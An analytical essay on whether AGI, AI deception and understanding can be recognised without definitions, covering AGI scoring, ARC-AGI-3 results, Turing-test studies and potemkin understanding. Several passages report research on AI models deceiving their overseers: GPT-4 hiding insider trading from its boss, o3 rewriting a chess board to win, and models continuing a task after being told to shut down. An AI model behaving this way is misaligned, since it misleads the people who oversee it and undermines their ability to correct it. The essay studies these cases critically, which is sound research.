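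AGI is still a coherent idea. A system that satisfied all of these definitions would clearly be AGI, and a pocket calculator, which satisfies none of them, clearly isn't. Between them is a very large range of borderline cases, and Astra seems to be one. Asking whether a borderline system is AGI isn't useful until someone says which measure they mean.

### Scoring ten abilities

Writing down how AGI will be measured at least makes it possible to show that a prediction is wrong. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* and grades his own predictions a year later. Lee notes that Benaich's latest set, from October 2026, ends with "AGI 2027" but gives no definition, and asks how anyone will grade it. The LEAP panel had a definition: AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

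*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues and co-signed by Marcus, is the most detailed attempt at a criterion. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the researchers took ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists had built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

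| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

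These scores are old, and by August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues had not added newer models to the project's website. The breakdown is more useful than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights but acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. The choice affects the score a good deal. GPT-5 would score 63% if long-term memory storage were left out and the other nine abilities rescaled, and 97% if only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted. Even with equal weights, a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from yesterday, so the researchers recommend reporting the whole profile.

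Graders also have to use their judgement, because the tests vary in precision and the researchers expect different people to produce their own estimates. For example, one memory test is whether the system can recall what it discussed with somebody the day before, and a system that saved notes to a file might well pass. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system remembers through a scratchpad or in some other way. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, say that using a very long context window (the text that a model can take in at once) in place of lasting memory is a "contortion" that hides a weakness. A grader who agreed with Brockman would probably give the system a higher mark than one who agreed with Hendrycks.

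A written criterion also constrains only the people who stick to it. When Huang made his announcement in September, Marcus objected that it came with "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* replied that Marcus had helped to write a definition and then argued from a different one, a list of ten tasks from a bet. Forrester thinks several of those tasks look more like superintelligence. Marcus had already published both definitions, so he was not inventing a new standard, but having two did allow him to choose which one to apply.

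### One benchmark, two scores

Memory also explains the strangest thing about Astra's best-known result, which was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore to work out the goal and how the game behaves. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models could solve almost none in May 2026, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

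In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other set-up used OpenAI's software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% in the other.

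Both figures can be defended. Human players keep their train of thought between moves, so it seems a little unfair to test a machine without letting it do the same. But the standard set-up allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and Astra fell well short of that.

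The higher score still surprised the test's designers, who had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to learn a game. With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a narrow range of skills and, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Mike Knoop, an ARC Prize co-founder, said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

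ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this is not moving the goalposts, though it might look like it. A test of this kind is good for ruling systems out, because a model that can't learn a simple game is not AGI. By November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The benchmark can therefore no longer rule out the best models, at least in the more generous set-up that these figures presumably reflect.

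### The AGI clause

For some years a good deal of money depended on someone recognising AGI. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and had a licence to use its technology, but the licence did not extend to AGI. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had achieved AGI, though it was not a neutral judge because OpenAI was a party to the contract. The two companies reportedly also considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this measure because products that are not generally intelligent, such as the iPhone, also make billions.

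In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress, so the payments no longer depended on anyone's judgment about AGI. When reporters at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler quotes him calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

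OpenAI does not appear to have declared AGI while the panel had this role, so the experts had nothing to verify, and nobody found out whether they would have agreed. The change need not be an admission that no panel could recognise AGI, because the companies may simply have wanted predictable payments, however good the experts were.

A panel could have settled the contract even if it was wrong about AGI, because the parties had promised to accept its decision. The Supreme Court handled obscenity convictions in much the same way during the *Redrup* years. To learn whether experts can recognise AGI, someone would have to ask them to judge the same systems separately and compare their answers. Even if the experts agreed, they would lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs, because no later test would show whether they were right.

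## Can deception or understanding in an AI system be recognised without a definition?

People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI can still agree on what it did. Deception and understanding are harder to judge because they depend partly on what produced the behaviour. For example, two systems can output the same false sentence when only one is trying to mislead, and two students can give the same right answer when only one has understood the question.

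### A lie in the transcript

Recognition is appealing because most readers need no definition of deception to call GPT-4's behaviour in one well-known experiment a lie. Researchers had the model play an investment manager at a struggling firm. It received an insider tip, traded on it and then had to explain the trade to its boss. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) quotes its written reasoning: "I can't admit to acting on insider information". The model then planned an answer that would not raise suspicion.

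Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that produces similar results by tossing two coins. One coin decides whether it trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time the system trades and hides it, although nothing in the system is aimed at what the user believes. Someone who saw only those cases would call it a liar, but anyone who saw all the cases would notice that it confesses just as often when it has done nothing wrong.

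*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes deception as easy to grasp intuitively but hard to define precisely. Philosophers usually define it as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed a formal version for AI, which adds that the deceiver must not hold that belief. A transcript may show that a user ended up with a false belief, but it doesn't directly show what the system believed or intended.

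*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a case in which a user asks a model a multiple-choice question about viruses. He says that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon, while a wrong one will make the project fail. He tells the model to reply with a single letter, and it answers C, which is wrong.

This could be a lie, if the model knows the right answer and wants the user to believe the wrong one. It could also be an error, but ignorance is an unlikely explanation if the model answers correctly when researchers ask the same question without the threat. The model could also be playing along with a scenario it does not believe, or it could be reading the user's message as an instruction about how to refuse when it may type only one letter.

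When Smith and his co-authors tried this on Google's Gemma 3, the model often ignored the one-letter rule and added that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which a liar who wants to be believed would not usually admit. They think Gemma was probably trying to refuse and follow the instruction at the same time, though they allow that it may have meant to deceive and been unable to leave out the disclaimer.

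### Stick insects and secret agents

Smith and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, were interested in such cases because anyone building a deception detector has to test it on examples already labelled deceptive or honest. They concluded that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can label with confidence.

Deception is hard to recognise partly because it comes in degrees of sophistication. A stick insect fools predators with its body and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A dog that whines at the door, as if it needed the toilet, and then runs off to play is harder to classify. It may intend to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is to see how it responds when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining regardless, it is probably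 acting from habit. The same reasoning applies to a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

Role-play also makes deception harder to recognise. In one item from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him they were. MASK would count this answer as dishonest, but Gemini also described itself snapping to attention, "my posture ramrod straight", which suggests it was writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to send it prompts of this kind, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

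A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case Gemini was being honest when it falsely said "I am Qwen".

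The nurses who sensed infections in newborn babies could check their judgement with a blood test. The nearest equivalent for deception is a model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues considered a sound source of labels for 2025 models. But a researcher who relied on it would mislabel as honest every deception the model did not write down, and those are the cases where a detector is most needed.

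*AI Deception* (2025) leaves out intention and defines deception by its effects. A system deceives when its signals lead someone to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. This definition is easier to apply, and deception can harm its victim just as much without intent. As Shkolnikov remarks, old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers too. Smith and colleagues keep intention for a practical reason. Developers can measure flattery and train it away, but a system that is trying to deceive them may behave well while they are measuring.

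Shkolnikov suggests a way to look for something like intention. In the trading example, a model can deny a trade it made or confess to one it did not make. Both statements are false, but only the denial protects its gains, so a model that favours false denials over false confessions is probably responding to the advantage. His experiments on two families of models gave mixed results. Some behaviour that looked deceptive did not have the mechanism it suggested. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured the deceptive answer, which is roughly the evidence one would look for in the dog.

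### The talking apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which persuaded many people. According to Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, the researchers relied on a "know-it-when-you-see-it" logic and never said what would count as evidence. Then Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. One of Nim's sentences was 16 signs long, but it was mostly a repeated request for an orange.

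Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. Their best example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and pretended to be blind so the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Another study reported that models hacked a chess game to win, but its definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

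They also suspect that some model behaviour seems alarming partly because the stories around it are menacing. If researchers tell a model both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down, it will sometimes keep going. A model with contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, but this would not cause alarm.

One reply is that a single case can prove that something is possible, and the researchers who ran the trading experiment claimed no more than that. How much an anecdote proves depends on how easily a more ordinary process could have produced it. An ape that signs constantly will sometimes produce a fitting pair of signs by luck. Luck is a poor explanation for a written plan to mislead a manager, although role-play is still a possible one. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that the experiments are unrealistic and often test no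 hypothesis, but still calls the behaviour concerning and proposes monitoring incidents in ordinary use. This would answer the complaint about contrived stories, but somebody would still have to decide which incidents count as scheming.

### How well do people spot lies?

People have a lifetime of practice at judging whether others are lying, but they are bad at it. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

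Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people fail to detect lies mainly because liars do not behave very differently from people telling the truth, rather than because they use the wrong cues. People say they look for shifty eyes, but eye contact has little to do with their verdicts, and their intuitions are more accurate than their stated beliefs about lying. This supports the elephant test, but is not very useful because intuition does only slightly better than chance. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment does not provide good enough cues.

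These results may not carry over to AI. A researcher can easily rerun a conversation with a model after changing one fact, which is impossible with a human suspect. This makes the sceptical-owner test much more practical for AI.

### What a conversation reveals

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should hold typed conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. The Turing test is in effect an elephant test for minds. The philosopher Ned Block wrote in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that early discussions of the test treated intelligence as a way of acting that was "hard to define, but easy enough to recognize".

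*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, on a split screen, and then decided which was human. The researchers instructed some of the systems to play a shy young person who knew a lot about internet culture. A later experiment with 205 new participants allowed 15 minutes. The table gives the results as reported in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* and Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026).

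| System | Persona? | Minutes | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | No | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA (1960s) | No | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA (1960s) | No | 15 | 17% |

Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human about twice as often when it played a shy young person, though the role did not make it twice as intelligent. They saw spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a machine could lose by knowing too much. Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". ELIZA, which picks out keywords and returns stock phrases, still beat a real person almost a quarter of the time in the shorter test.

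The judges might have failed because the machines' text was just like a person's, or because they missed differences that were there. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities using 3,824 human judges. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving irony or deception, and judges saw one human answer and one GPT answer. On a scale where zero means guessing, people asked to pick out the human answer scored 1.10 when the other answer came from GPT-4 but only 0.27 when it came from GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as typos and punctuation distinguished the human answers from GPT-5's with about 92% accuracy. GPT-5 itself scored 2.01 as a judge.

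Zhao and colleagues also asked the judges what had guided them. GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices, so its results fit the phrase "I know it when I see it" better than the human judges' did. The human judges described their reasons fairly well, but those reasons were not very good.

### Aunt Bertha's machine

Block thought that even a perfect judge could be fooled. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Suppose a large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far.

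Such a machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Both think he is brilliant until they learn how he does it. For Block, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

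Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would be too large. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table covering every 100-word conversation would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument is about what intelligence is, so it only requires the machine to be possible in principle. But the table's size matters when judging a real system, because it rules out a complete table as the explanation of good conversation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a similar point with multiplication, where a table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. The paper concludes that treating language models as look-up tables is highly implausible in the cases it discusses.

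*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. If that is right, a good enough observer would not need to look inside the machine.

### Defining a haiku

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that models that could define a concept often could not apply it, which is the reverse of the elephant test. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not fit it, and said when asked that the line did not rhyme.

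The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example that met the researchers' constraints and editing one as requested. On yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

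Definitions are a good test for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define haiku wrongly and also write them with the wrong number of syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues call it "potemkin understanding" when a model passes a test that would show understanding in a person but still gets the concept wrong.

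They support the comparison with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, which is weaker evidence than giving people the same tasks would provide. The Princeton students presumably understood the concept of furniture, yet they changed their minds about whether it included bookends. Some of the tasks, such as spotting a psychological bias in a Reddit post, also seem likely to produce borderline cases.

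The models are also old now, and there were signs of change even in 2025. When models judged their own examples, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency, where 1 is random, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another test. A model that can help produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis must be able to apply many definitions correctly.

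The problem persists. *PotARCin* (2026) had five models write the rule behind a visual puzzle as a computer program, and then use the rule in other ways. Where the program was right and another answer was wrong, the program and the answer agreed 21.1% of the time on one set of puzzles and 17.1% on another. The models were evidently not applying the rules they had written. But these percentages do not measure how common such mistakes are, because a correct rule will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer.

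### Looking inside

People judge whether others understand something from their behaviour alone. Teachers, for example, judge pupils' understanding from their exam answers. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language in all essential ways would deserve as much credit for understanding it as a human speaker.

This is a fair objection to anyone who demands more of machines out of prejudice. But the teacher assumes that the pupil's mind works much like other people's, and so a pupil who can answer these questions can probably answer similar ones. With a language model, that assumption needs checking. If it turned out to be false, that would not prove that the model understands nothing. Block himself thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours.

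Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that research on the inner workings of language models makes it increasingly hard to maintain that they merely imitate. They discuss grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. The network can give identical answers to the training questions at both stages, so testing it only on those questions could not tell the stages apart, but examining the network might show whether it was recalling answers or working them out. They also find that models use several quite different mechanisms in parallel, in ways that differ from human thought.

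Beckmann and Queloz add that the findings are evidence against mere imitation only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. A researcher who finds a mechanism inside a model still has to explain why it counts as understanding. Recognition doesn't help much with that, because nobody has as much experience with mechanisms inside language models as people have with dogs, chairs and each other.
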